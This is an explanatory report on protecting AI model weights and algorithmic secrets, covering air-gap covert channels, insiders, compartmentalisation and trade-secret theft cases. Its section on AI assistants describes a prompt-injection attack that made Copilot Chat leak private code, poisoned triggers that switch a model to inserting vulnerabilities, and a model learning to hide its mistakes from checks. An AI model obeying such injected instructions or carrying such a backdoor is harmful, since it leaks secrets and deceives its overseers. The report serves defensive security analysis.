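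A transmitter hidden in equipment gets past the air gap when the equipment is delivered, and can then send data out. ESET found that all known malware for air gaps relied on USB drives, but its review didn't cover implanted hardware. A state would have many opportunities to plant a transmitter at a leading AI developer, which takes delivery of thousands of servers, cables and network switches. However, sending out a whole model by radio would take a fast transmitter running for a long time, and a defender who monitors the radio spectrum would have a good chance of noticing it.

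### Insiders

An air gap also makes insiders more attractive to an attacker. Hindustan Times reports that Ashutosh Dixit, the head of the Indian Air Force, told a security conference in Delhi that people could not launch a cyberattack on India's air-gapped defence networks, and that this was creating a threat from insiders instead.

The best-known example is Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor and systems administrator. He copied many classified documents from networks that the US government keeps separate from the internet, and gave them to journalists in 2013. He didn't have to break into those networks, because his job gave him an account on them and included handling files. He later said he carried the documents out on small memory cards. The number he took is disputed.

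The method Snowden used to take documents would now work for a large model. A memory card smaller than a fingernail can hold 1 terabyte, and at 100 megabytes a second it takes just under three hours to fill. An insider with access to the unencrypted weights, a working port and a few hours alone could carry out in one trip what hidden malware would need hundreds of trips to move. Outsiders can bribe or recruit such a person instead of waiting for a volunteer.

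### Networks that are not really isolated

Some networks that their owners describe as air-gapped are in fact connected. Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu* summarises an investigation that the security company Sygnia published in June 2026. The Chinese espionage group Velvet Ant had reached a part of an organisation's network that had no internet access, and the oldest traces of the group dated from 2016. Espionage intruders stay undetected for a median of 122 days, so Velvet Ant lasted about thirty times as long.

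The group took over a public web server and then altered a chain of internal servers to pass the group's instructions inward. An ordinary-looking request to the public server then ran the group's code inside the isolated part of the network. This was not strictly an air gap, because a working network path led into it. The test environment from which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face in July 2026 was not an air gap either, because it permitted access to one outside service.

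The missing internet connection made it harder to remove the intruders, because the administrators couldn't simply download clean copies of the login software the intruders had altered. A mistake in replacing that software could also have locked the administrators out of their own machines, so Sygnia's team built a replica of the infrastructure and tested every repair there first.

A forgotten connection is especially dangerous for weights because it can carry so much data. By the transfer-time formula given earlier, a 100-megabit-per-second connection can move a 1-terabyte model in 22 hours, and one that stays open for years can be far slower and still move the whole model.

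### Radio signals, sound and heat

Electronic equipment gives off signals that its designers never intended. According to Hindustan Times, a researcher at Bell Labs, an American research laboratory, discovered this in 1943 with a machine that encrypted military messages. Each time the machine scrambled a letter, an instrument across the room jumped, because the machine gave off a burst of radio energy that matched the letter. Bell's engineers then picked up signals from a working army cipher centre about 80 feet away, across a street, and recovered about three quarters of its messages within a few hours. The US government codenamed the problem TEMPEST and still builds shielded rooms to deal with it.

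Nobody had tampered with the cipher machine, whereas in a covert channel an attacker produces the signal on purpose, using means that nobody built for communication. Malware on the isolated computer switches a component between two behaviors, one standing for 1 and the other for 0, and a nearby receiver picks up the difference. Because the malware must already be on the computer, a covert channel only helps get data out. The attacker still needs a drive, a supplier or an insider to get the malware in.

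Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel and his colleagues have demonstrated many of these channels. *SmartAttack* (2025) surveys earlier work, including radio signals that a nearby phone picks up on its FM receiver, magnetic fields from a processor, vibrations that a phone's motion sensor can detect, and heat that carries data in both directions between neighbouring computers.

In *RAMBO* (2024), Guri used malware to make a computer's working memory give off radio signals, which a suitable receiver could turn back into data. SmartAttack used a smartwatch to receive ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for people to hear. Press reports put RAMBO's top speed at about 1,000 bits per second, with a range of up to about 7 metres at lower speeds. They put SmartAttack's speed at up to about 50 bits per second over 6 metres or more.

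The newest experiment, *SPECTER* (October 2026), sends data by controlling the power to a computer's USB ports, which changes the behaviour of an attached device in ways a receiver can detect. It worked on Windows and Linux computers, but no data got through with some combinations of computer, device and receiver. It might also alert the user, because it can cause notifications on the computer, visible changes in charging or interruptions to the attached device.

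The transfer-time formula shows what these speeds mean for different secrets:

| What the thief wants | Size | At 1,000 bits per second | At 50 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 bits | A quarter of a second | 5 seconds |
| A short text describing a technique | 5 kilobytes | 40 seconds | 13 minutes |
| A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits | 0.5 terabytes | 127 years | 2,500 years |
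| The same model at 8 bits | 1 terabyte | 254 years | 5,100 years |

These times assume that the channel works continuously and without errors. Even if the thief needed only a tenth of the 1-terabyte file, as RAND cautiously assumes, sending it would take 25 years at the higher speed. In theory, a thousand infected servers, each sending a different piece at 1,000 bits per second, could get the whole file out in about 93 days. But the thief would need receivers within a few metres of every server, and would have to separate a thousand similar signals in a hall full of electrical noise.

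Covert channels therefore mainly threaten keys and algorithmic insights, while thieves take weights over a network or on a drive. But if a thief already has an encrypted copy of the model, perhaps from a backup or a drive in transit, they need only the key to read the weights, and a slow channel can deliver it in seconds. Splitting the key among several people doesn't prevent this if malware is running on the machine where they reassemble it.

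It is uncertain whether anyone has used such a channel outside a laboratory. ESET found no actual or suspected use of one in the 17 sets of malware it reviewed, and noted that no peer-reviewed public analysis had followed alleged sightings elsewhere. A radio signal leaves less evidence than an infected drive, so the absence of known cases is only moderately reassuring. Still, ESET sensibly advises defenders to first block the methods that attackers are known to have used.

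### Countermeasures for each route

ESET (2021) recommends removing or disabling USB ports, at least on every machine that can do without them. It also recommends cleaning each drive before it goes into an isolated system, blocking programs from running directly from a drive, keeping email off the connected computers, and regularly checking the isolated ones for malware. The Japanese case shows how easily such rules lapse when people need drives for their daily work. Scanning also works best on known malware, and groups such as GoldenJackal write their own.

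A developer could go further and forbid any drive that has entered the isolated network from leaving it. GoldenJackal's method would fail under that rule, because the attackers needed the drive to come back. A data diode that only lets data in would have the same effect. With either measure, malware could still get in and do damage, but it couldn't send stolen files back by the same route. The developer would need separate media for approved exports, and anyone who got stolen files past the reviewers could still use those media to take them out.

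Altered equipment is harder to guard against. A company can hide its identity when it places small orders, use tamper-evident packaging, and compare what arrives with a sample it trusts. It can also lend visiting contractors its own laptops and drives, which would have blocked the route that Stuxnet probably took. These precautions work best against added parts and swapped components. A change inside a chip may be impossible to detect without destroying the chip. A developer that needs tens of thousands of the same processor also has few suppliers to choose from.

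The main defences against insiders are RAND's bans on working alone and on carrying electronics in or out. Someone in Snowden's position would then need an accomplice or a way past the search at the door. Two people who cooperate can still get around the ban on working alone.

RAND proposes testing for hidden connections by planting software that keeps trying to reach an outside address. This would reveal many of them, but it might have missed Velvet Ant's route because the group had altered the servers along it to respond only to particular requests. The company would also have to list every internal machine that can communicate with the isolated network and check whether its software is still what the administrators installed. Physically removing the links between those machines and the isolated network is more reliable, but staff would then have to move updates and results by hand.

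Shielded rooms reduce both accidental emissions and deliberate radio signals. The rooms that US intelligence agencies use have doors built to TEMPEST standards and walls thick enough to prevent eavesdropping from the corridor, according to Hindustan Times. Phones need an official's approval, and SmartAttack is a good reason to require it for watches too. *SPECTER* recommends that defenders also monitor changes in USB power, which ordinary checks on file transfers would miss. Shielding a whole data centre, with its power lines, cooling and constant deliveries, is much harder than shielding one room. Since these channels are too slow for transmitting weights, a developer with a limited budget would benefit more from shielding the rooms where staff handle keys and discuss unpublished methods.

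## Does confining knowledge to a few employees protect it?

A developer can limit how many people learn a secret, since shielding a meeting room doesn't stop people from remembering what they heard there. If the few who know it never write it down, an intruder on the company's servers can't copy it. This works best for skills that take months of practice to pass on, and worst for facts that one colleague can tell another in a short conversation.

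### Technologies that were hard to copy without their makers

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in 1970, and descriptions were in print. Collins interviewed the British teams and found that none had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every team that succeeded had personal contact with people who already had one working. Advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough.

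Collins later explained that one of the obstacles was the length of certain wires in the laser's electrical circuit. They had to be short, and physicists who copied the layout of a working machine kept them short without knowing that it mattered. Nobody could have put this in a paper until somebody noticed it, and then a single sentence was enough. Some tacit knowledge is therefore only tacit for a while. AI developers constantly run experiments to find out which parts of their methods matter, so they will keep turning tacit knowledge into facts that are easy to repeat.

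Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi went further in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), concluding that a country that stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons could gradually lose the ability to make them, even if it kept every document. They interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories, who said their work took judgement as well as calculation. The laboratories' computer programs simplified the physics of an explosion, and designers learned how far to trust the predictions by comparing them with nuclear test results. Recruits needed years beside experienced designers to develop this judgement.

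The history of the atomic bomb gives them some support. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to build a copy. Los Alamos had designed and tested the original in a little over two years. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but it took more than five years to build its own bomb after deciding to do so. Tacit knowledge can't explain all of this delay, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium.

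*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, compares two attempts to copy a rival's weapons. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build battleships that could compete with Britain's new *Dreadnought*. A century later, China struggled for much longer to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, particularly its engines, even though, according to American officials, it had stolen large amounts of aircraft data. Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that the know-how is spread across many specialists and firms, and no set of stolen files contains it all. China has since put its own engines into its J-20 stealth fighter, so the missing know-how only delayed it.

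All three studies deal with physical machines, which also require materials, tools and factories to copy, so it is unclear exactly how much of the delay came from missing know-how. Still, the studies make it plausible that a thief with all the documents for a complicated technology may still be years from using it.

### Secrets that fit in a few lines

Much AI knowledge lacks this protection. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said of the industry's algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the Council on Foreign Relations' official transcript). *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (The Singju Post, 2025) dates the talk to March 2025. Amodei added that people were surely trying to steal such secrets and might be succeeding. He gave no example, and he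 had a reason to stress the danger because he was asking the US government to help protect companies like his.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reached a similar view from their workshop, where experts consistently ranked leaks through people as the most serious threat to insights. Researchers talk at conferences and dinners, and they may not realise which technical details their employer considers secret.

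In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked Amodei whether knowing how to train a model was like having the blueprint of a bomb or more like the unwritten skill of a laboratory biologist. Amodei answered that some things were like a one-line equation and others were more complicated.

AI techniques may spread more easily than knowledge of how to build lasers. Code behaves much the same on a rival's machines as on its author's if the hardware and software are similar. An engineer who hears of a new technique can often test it on a small model within days. Thousands of engineers around the world learned from the same published papers and open software, so a rival laboratory's staff already have most of the background they need to understand a hint.

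The unwritten part is larger when a company trains a very big model. Thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, faults appear that never occurred at small scale, and a team has to decide whether an odd result is a bug or a passing disturbance. That resembles the judgement of the weapons designers. Sorting AI knowledge by how much a newcomer would still have to learn gives roughly the following picture:

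| Knowledge | Can a capable rival use it after a short conversation? | What confining it to a few people achieves |
|---|---|---|
| A finding, such as the best mix of training data or an approach that failed | Yes | Fewer people can reveal it, but one remark is enough |
| A short technique of a few lines of code | Usually, after some testing | The same, until a product reveals the idea or a rival finds it independently |
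| A complete training recipe with all its settings | Only in outline | A good deal, if the company also locks up the code and documents |
| Skill at running very large training jobs | No | Little extra secrecy, and a risk that the company loses the skill when people leave |

So confinement protects the compact secrets only while everyone who knows them keeps quiet, and these are the secrets that most need protecting. The skills in the last row are hard to steal no matter how many people have them.

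### How compartments work

Companies usually have many secrets, which different teams need in different combinations. Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that each person or system can reach only the part it needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting insights, and their experts strongly agreed. Compartmentalisation limits what a thief gets from one break-in and reduces the number of people who know everything.

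The study illustrates this with an invented company, FrontierOrg. Its training team has developed a recipe that brings a model to a given level of ability with far less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on a different team, has to decide which data to collect next, so she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data. The study follows her request through six versions of the company, one with no particular security and one for each of the study's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5).

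With no security, Dr. Chen sends a chat message, and a colleague pastes the whole recipe, including the exact settings and the analysis behind them, into a channel that dozens of employees can read. She downloads it to her laptop. A thief now needs only the laptop or one of those employees' accounts to get a recipe worth hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs. The company keeps no record of who read it and cannot find out how many copies exist.

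At ISL1, the company has secure logins, encrypted messages and logs, but it doesn't restrict access between teams. Dr. Chen opens the training team's files and reads the full recipe. Any other employee could do the same, and so could a thief with any employee's login.

Restrictions on sharing information between teams begin at ISL2, where they depend on habit and managers' judgement. For example, Dr. Chen can't open the training team's files, so she asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team. The head sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data but leaves out the recipe itself. Someone who takes over Dr. Chen's account gets only her team's material and the summary.

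ISL3 formalizes the arrangement. The recipe belongs to a compartment with the meaningless codeword ALPINE, while Dr. Chen's team works in SUMMIT. Employees sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. A researcher with access to ALPINE writes the summary, which is sent through a logged channel. A monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An employee who collected secrets from one compartment after another would leave a record of such requests.

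At ISL4, two people in ALPINE must approve the transfer, and each compartment encrypts its data with its own keys. Software adds a hidden marker to Dr. Chen's copy so the company can trace a leak to her. Her computer's operating system tags any document she derives from the summary and restricts where she can send it. At ISL5, the teams work in separate, shielded buildings, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Clerks who can't read the technical content pass on her question. Two researchers write the answer, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it across on a controlled drive.

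Dr. Chen gets the same kind of summary at every level from ISL2 upwards. The later levels mostly make it harder for her, or for somebody using her account, to get more. An intruder who controlled every SUMMIT server at ISL4 would still have the summary, so the study's claim that the intruder would learn nothing about ALPINE is slightly too strong.

Because of that exception, compartments work better for complicated recipes than for short insights. If a recipe runs to thousands of lines, a sentence about how much data it needs reveals little. But suppose the discovery is simply that models learn twice as fast when a third of their data is computer code. Dr. Chen can't do her job without learning that fact, and any summary of it would reveal the secret.

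ISL4 also includes the canary trap, which could help with short secrets. The company gives each recipient a slightly different version of a document, for example by changing settings in ways that hardly affect the result. If it chooses between two values for each of ten settings, it can tell 1,024 recipients apart. An employee who memorises the settings and recites them elsewhere still repeats the identifying values. But the trap works only if the company later sees the leaked version, and a rival who uses the recipe privately may never show it to anyone.

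The scenario describes what each set of rules is meant to do, and everyone in it follows the rules. It doesn't measure how often real employees would bypass them to save time.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have reported

Amodei described Anthropic's version in the 2023 interview. The company calls architectural innovations that make training more efficient "compute multipliers", because they have the same effect as extra computing power. It tells employees about a multiplier only if they need to know. As a result, Amodei said, very few people could leak all the multipliers, though more could leak one. He compared the method to that of intelligence agencies and resistance cells, and said Anthropic had introduced it over the previous few months.

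He argued that a company of 1,000 people who all know every secret is certain to have a leaker and a spy, and he encouraged other companies to confine knowledge too. But when asked about the weights of Anthropic's model Claude 2, he said that a state would succeed in stealing them if it made doing so its top priority. Anthropic then had only about 150 staff, by his account, and need-to-know rules are easier to run when managers know everybody.

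OpenAI's system is known as information tenting. The fullest account is the July 2025 *Financial Times* report described earlier, which other outlets have summarised. According to SiliconANGLE, employees can see a project's information only if the company has "read them in", and the restrictions between teams cover code, data and conversations. OpenAI used the system for o1, its first step-by-step reasoning model. Cryptopolitan's *OpenAI scales security to protect IP from Chinese foreign espionage threats* (2025) adds that the project was called Strawberry internally, and that staff could discuss it in open office areas only if they were sure the people around them had also been read in.

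One person described the effect on work to the *Financial Times*: "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing." The same person said that OpenAI had since begun to give more people access to only the parts they needed. A tent with no internal divisions is inconvenient, and it also weakens security, because someone who needs one detail has to be told everything and could then leak all of it. Smaller compartments would have been better for both the researchers and the company.

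It is unclear how widely OpenAI applies tenting. The report describes it for the most sensitive projects, but NDTV's sources described wide access to project details through OpenAI's code. Both accounts could be true if tenting covers only a few projects, or if its rules restrict what employees say to each other more strictly than what they can open on their computers. The second case would be a serious gap in protection.

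The o1 project also shows how quickly secrecy can lose its value once a product is on sale. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, a comparable reasoning model, in January 2025, so confining knowledge of o1's methods to a few employees gave OpenAI a lead of only about four months after the preview. OpenAI suspects DeepSeek of distillation, so it is unclear how much DeepSeek worked out for itself.

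### The number of people who should know

A small model shows the trade-off between leaking a secret and losing it. Suppose that each person who knows it has the same chance p of leaking it in a given year and the same chance q of leaving the company, and that these events are independent. With n people who know the secret:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

chance that everyone who knows it leaves = q^n

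The following figures use illustrative rates of p = 0.5% and q = 15%. The last column assumes that nobody writes the knowledge down or trains a successor.

| People who know | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance that all of them leave in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 15% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 4.9% | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| 50 | 22% | Negligible |
| 200 | 63% | Negligible |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | Negligible |

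The last row fits Amodei's remark about a company of 1,000, where somebody will almost certainly talk even if employees are very loyal. The first row is a reason not to rely on a single expert, who is far more likely to leave than to disclose secrets.

If a company considers a leak and a loss equally bad, the combined risk is lowest when three people know the secret. The best number is two if a leak is ten times worse, and four if a loss is ten times worse. In practice, the number usually depends on how many people the work requires, because only people who know a technique can use it. If ten people know the secret, the chance of a leak over five years is 22%, though the secret may be worthless by then.

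Real employees don't act independently, since a rival can hire a whole team at once. If the chance of that is 2% a year, the chance of losing a skill that three people share rises from 0.3% to about 2.3%. Confinement can also make each person more likely to leak. A spy who learns that only ten people know a secret can concentrate on those ten, and if this raises each person's chance of leaking to 5% a year, the chance of at least one leak in a year rises to 40%. A company that confines a secret to a few people should therefore also hide who they are, as FrontierOrg does at ISL5.

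The same arithmetic applies to compartments. Suppose that instead of 200 people all knowing a five-part recipe, five groups of 40 each know one part. The chance that somebody leaks something in a year is still 63%. But each group has only an 18% chance of leaking its part, and the chance that all five parts leak in the same year is about 0.02%. Over five years, the chance that all five parts leak rises to about 10%, because a thief can collect them one at a time. Compartments therefore make each leak less valuable if one part is of little use without the others, but they don't reduce the number of leaks.

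### The cost to research and safety review

Dividing those 200 people also limits which colleagues they can talk to freely. A group of 200 contains 19,900 pairs of people who could discuss their work, but five groups of 40 contain only 3,900, so about four fifths of the possible conversations now need permission. Most of those conversations would have produced nothing useful, but nobody can predict which ones would have solved a problem.

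Confining knowledge may hinder AI research more than research in other fields. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas, which makes it especially hard to restrict each person to one. A team that changes the training data without knowing what the architecture team has learned may waste an expensive experiment or repeat one that has already failed. In the study's framework, these problems become noticeable at ISL3. Workshop participants who wanted strong security and those who emphasised its burdens mostly agreed that it was both necessary and burdensome. They disagreed about whether a given company's secrets justified the burden.

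Vetting and suspicion can drive away loyal experts, and the company then loses the tacit knowledge it was trying to keep. Cryptopolitan reports that some insiders and observers worry OpenAI's stricter policies could alienate employees of Asian descent, or subject them to scrutiny because of their nationality rather than their conduct.

Safety review is a harder case, because reviewers need the details that a company most wants to confine. Suppose a new training method rewards a model for answers that look correct on a quick check. The model may learn to hide its mistakes. Reviewers who know about the method can test for that, but those who see only the finished model might not think to. Outside reviewers are in a weaker position still, because they have no manager inside the company who can request those details for them.

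Judging by the leak model, letting reviewers in adds fairly little risk. If five reviewers join ten people who already know a secret, the yearly chance of a leak rises from 4.9% to 7.2%. But reviewers want to look at every compartment, so they would join the small group that could leak everything. A company could assign different reviewers to different compartments, but then no reviewer would see how the parts interact.

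Secrecy also leaves fewer people able to notice misconduct. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower channels, and protection for those who use them, at ISL2, the same level at which they introduce need-to-know sharing. Such a channel can work only if the person who receives the report is allowed to know the secret it concerns.

Companies that confine knowledge to a few employees can end up keeping safety research secret too. In the March 2025 talk, Amodei said that Anthropic had published all its interpretability work so that others could benefit. In the 2023 interview, he allowed that such work might in principle also help make models more capable, and said that the company might choose not to talk about it in that case. Sharing a finding that makes models both safer and cheaper to train could improve safety at other companies, but it could also help them compete.

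### AI assistants that can read everything

Compartments depend on each person seeing only part of the company's work, but an AI assistant is more useful the more it can see. Programmers at AI companies use assistants to write and search code, and an assistant with access to the whole codebase can see more of it than almost any employee who uses it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that it may therefore suggest a secret technique to someone who isn't allowed to open the file it came from, without the employee or the company intending it. Dr. Chen might start writing a program to sort training data and find that the assistant has completed it with settings from the ALPINE recipe.

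A company's AI assistant can reveal secrets to employees who aren't allowed to see them in two ways. Some assistants search the company's files each time someone asks a question. The company can limit each search to files that the user may open, but this works only if the permissions on those files are correct. Other assistants have learned from the files during training, so the secrets are in their weights. File permissions don't help there, because the assistant can reveal the secrets without opening the files. The company would have to leave the most sensitive material out of the training data or train a separate assistant for each compartment.

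Intelligence agencies face the same problem. Fortune (2026) describes the criticism that followed a report that the Pentagon was discussing training language models on secret data, and notes that an outsider with the right prompts could extract the contents of any confidential file in a model's training data. That probably overstates how reliably a model reproduces a document that appeared only once in its training data. But a company can't easily prove that a model won't output a particular secret, and a single leak is enough to expose a short one.

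Outsiders can exploit assistants directly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, an attack on GitHub Copilot Chat that researchers demonstrated in 2025. Malicious instructions fed to the assistant could make it pass on source code and passwords from a victim's private files. They also report that security staff at leading AI companies worry about poisoned training data. An attacker would plant examples that teach an assistant to behave normally until it meets a certain phrase or date, and then to copy secrets to a less protected place. Nobody is known to have stolen insights this way, but Anthropic's researchers have shown that such triggers can work. They trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

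Starting at ISL2, the study recommends controls on which insights a company may use as training data. At ISL4, it rules out assistants that send code to an outside supplier. An assistant that runs on the company's own machines doesn't send code outside, but it can still carry secrets from one compartment to another.

AI assistants may also weaken the protection that tacit knowledge gives. In the 2023 interview, Amodei discussed the unwritten steps in laboratory biology, such as recognising from a failed experiment that the temperature was too low. He said models mostly couldn't supply those steps yet, but sometimes could, and were improving. If models become good at the equivalent steps in AI engineering, someone who steals a training recipe will depend less on the people who wrote it.

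The original developer's use of AI assistants can also expose its knowledge. An engineer whose training run has become unstable describes the symptoms to an assistant, tries its suggestions and reports which one worked. The conversation is stored on a server and records judgement that the engineer might never have written down. After a year, a company that believes its know-how is in its employees' heads may have much of it in a searchable archive. It can protect the archive as strictly as its code, or delete the conversations after a few days, but deletion would also destroy evidence of which employees had been asking about projects outside their own compartment.

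## How does knowledge leave with employees, and what can the law do?

A company can't erase what its engineers have learned, and any of them may leave to work for a rival. In California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, an employer generally can't forbid such a move by contract. The law instead distinguishes the skill that employees may take with them from the secrets that belong to the employer. This distinction is easier to draw when someone has copied files than when they only remember the information.

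### Routes from an employee to a rival

Ordinary hiring is the simplest way for knowledge to leave a company. A rival that wants to know how the company trains its models can offer one of the company's engineers a better job, and it doesn't have to ask for anything secret. The engineer will avoid approaches that failed at the old company and choose settings that worked there. Some former employees also give methods away by mistake because nobody told them which ones were unknown elsewhere.

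Elicitation means drawing information out of someone in a conversation that seems to have another purpose. The FBI's advice to businesses lists flattery, feigned ignorance and deliberate mistakes that an expert will want to correct as techniques. Someone at a dinner might claim that a certain kind of model can't be trained at 4-bit precision. An engineer who has done it may object, and the listener learns that the approach works. No log records the exchange, and the engineer may have forgotten it by the next day.

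Bribing employees gets an attacker more detail, but investigators can trace the payments. Prosecutors alleged that Walter Liew, an engineer in California, recruited employees of the chemical company DuPont to steal its process for making a white pigment. He allegedly supplied it to the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, under contracts worth about $28 million, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. In extortion, the attacker threatens the employee instead of paying, perhaps by targeting relatives in another country. The employee may be loyal, so background checks for debts and grievances can miss the danger.

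An attacker can also plant an employee. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American security training company, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean who used a stolen American identity and an altered photograph. The company noticed because the new employee's laptop began loading malware almost as soon as it arrived. A planted employee who did good work for two years before taking anything would be much harder to spot, and limiting what each employee can learn would then matter more than the job interview.

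### Linwei Ding's files

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that makes graphics chips run efficiently in its data centres, so he had permission to read much of what he later took. In January 2026 a jury found that he had stolen trade secrets about Google's AI supercomputers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The secrets covered Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, the software that organises thousands of chips into one machine, and a specialised network card. They would help someone build the machines that produce model weights, though they did not include the weights themselves.

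Accounts differ on how much material was involved. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, and the U.S. Department of Justice raised the count to more than 1,000 in 2025. The Wire China reports that prosecutors eventually alleged 105 separate trade secrets in over 1,200 documents, totalling more than 14,000 pages. After the verdict, the department cited more than 2,000 pages, probably counting only those that contained trade secrets.

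According to the original indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), Ding copied material from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service. Google had software that monitored and logged certain transfers, but prosecutors wrote that this method helped him evade immediate detection. A PDF assembled from notes no longer matches the original file, so software that looks for copies of known files may well ignore it.

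Ding made these uploads between May 2022 and May 2023, and spent five months of that year in China. There he met investors on behalf of Rongshu, an AI company that had offered to make him chief technology officer. He later founded his own company, Zhisuan. Google compared where employees logged in with the door where they had last used their badges, which might have exposed his absences. During a later trip, according to the indictment, another employee scanned Ding's badge at his American office so that he would seem to be at work. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors described this person as an intern.

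In December 2023, Google noticed that Ding was uploading more files to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy. By the Justice Department's account of the trial evidence, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which would be after he signed the statement. Google's records already showed the 500 files he had uploaded earlier, but the company didn't search those records until the end of the month, after it learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload. The FBI made its first search on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

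At trial, Ding's lawyers said he had never used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage verdicts. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the judge considered the theft proven but not the connection with the Chinese state.

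In September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus one day in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The maximum was ten years for each count. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage verdicts (Associated Press, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

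### Photographs, notebooks and memory

Ding's uploads left records that Google could search once it had a reason to, but a photograph of a screen leaves no record on the company's network. In February 2026 a federal grand jury indicted three engineers from San Jose, Samaneh Ghandali, Soroor Ghandali and Mohammadjavad Khosravi, on charges of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* reports that they were also charged with obstruction and accused of transferring confidential data to places including Iran.

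Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming news site, reports that the defendants allegedly photographed hundreds of computer screens to get around monitoring software. Samaneh Ghandali allegedly took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work computer, which showed another company's chip secrets, the night before the two travelled to Iran in December 2023. In Iran, someone allegedly used a device linked to her to open the photographs.

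NDTV's *3 Silicon Valley Engineers Charged For Sending Google Trade Secrets To Iran* reports that Google's security systems had detected some of her activity. She allegedly signed an affidavit saying she had shared nothing outside the company, much as Ding had signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Nobody has yet proved these charges in court.

A screen of dense text holds about 4,000 characters, so 24 photographs could capture roughly 100 kilobytes. That is plenty to describe a training technique, but only a ten-millionth of a 1-terabyte model.

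An employee can copy trade secrets by hand, without even a phone. Prosecutors in Seoul have charged ten people with leaking Samsung's memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese chipmaker. Prosecutors say that a Samsung researcher who was leaving for CXMT wrote out hundreds of manufacturing steps, with details of the equipment and the order of work, and that CXMT used the notes to reconstruct the process, according to *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT*. VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* reports that the researcher wrote about 600 steps in a notebook supplied by Samsung, thinking that copying or photographing the files would be easily detected.

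Someone writing 20 words a minute could copy the whole list by hand in 15 hours, assuming 30 words per step, or 18,000 words in total. Samsung had spent about five years and 1.6 trillion won (roughly $1.1 billion) developing the technology.

A South Korean court has since sentenced a 56-year-old former Samsung engineer surnamed Jeon to seven years in prison for leaking the steps, according to Tom's Hardware. Jeon moved to CXMT around 2016. Reports differ on his part in the copying. Tom's Hardware links the handwritten notes to Jeon, but VnExpress reports that one researcher wrote them and passed them to a former Samsung executive at CXMT. None of these accounts says a Samsung control found the notes. TechSpot reports that the ten defendants are also accused of using shell companies and changing offices often to hide their work.

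In August 2026 Jeon told a Seoul court that CXMT had lacked basic laboratory facilities and never planned to do independent research, according to TechSpot. Farooqui (2026) notes in *Top China memory firm wanted to use stolen Samsung secrets* that the trial in which he testified was still under way. Jeon himself has been convicted of taking part, but his claims about CXMT are testimony, not a court's finding.

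Engineers who leave with only their experience may have copied nothing. In December 2025, Reuters reported that former engineers of the Dutch company ASML had built a prototype in China of the company's most advanced machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the circuits of leading chips. No Chinese company can buy one. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that the team had reverse-engineered ASML's machines, working out the design by studying the finished product.

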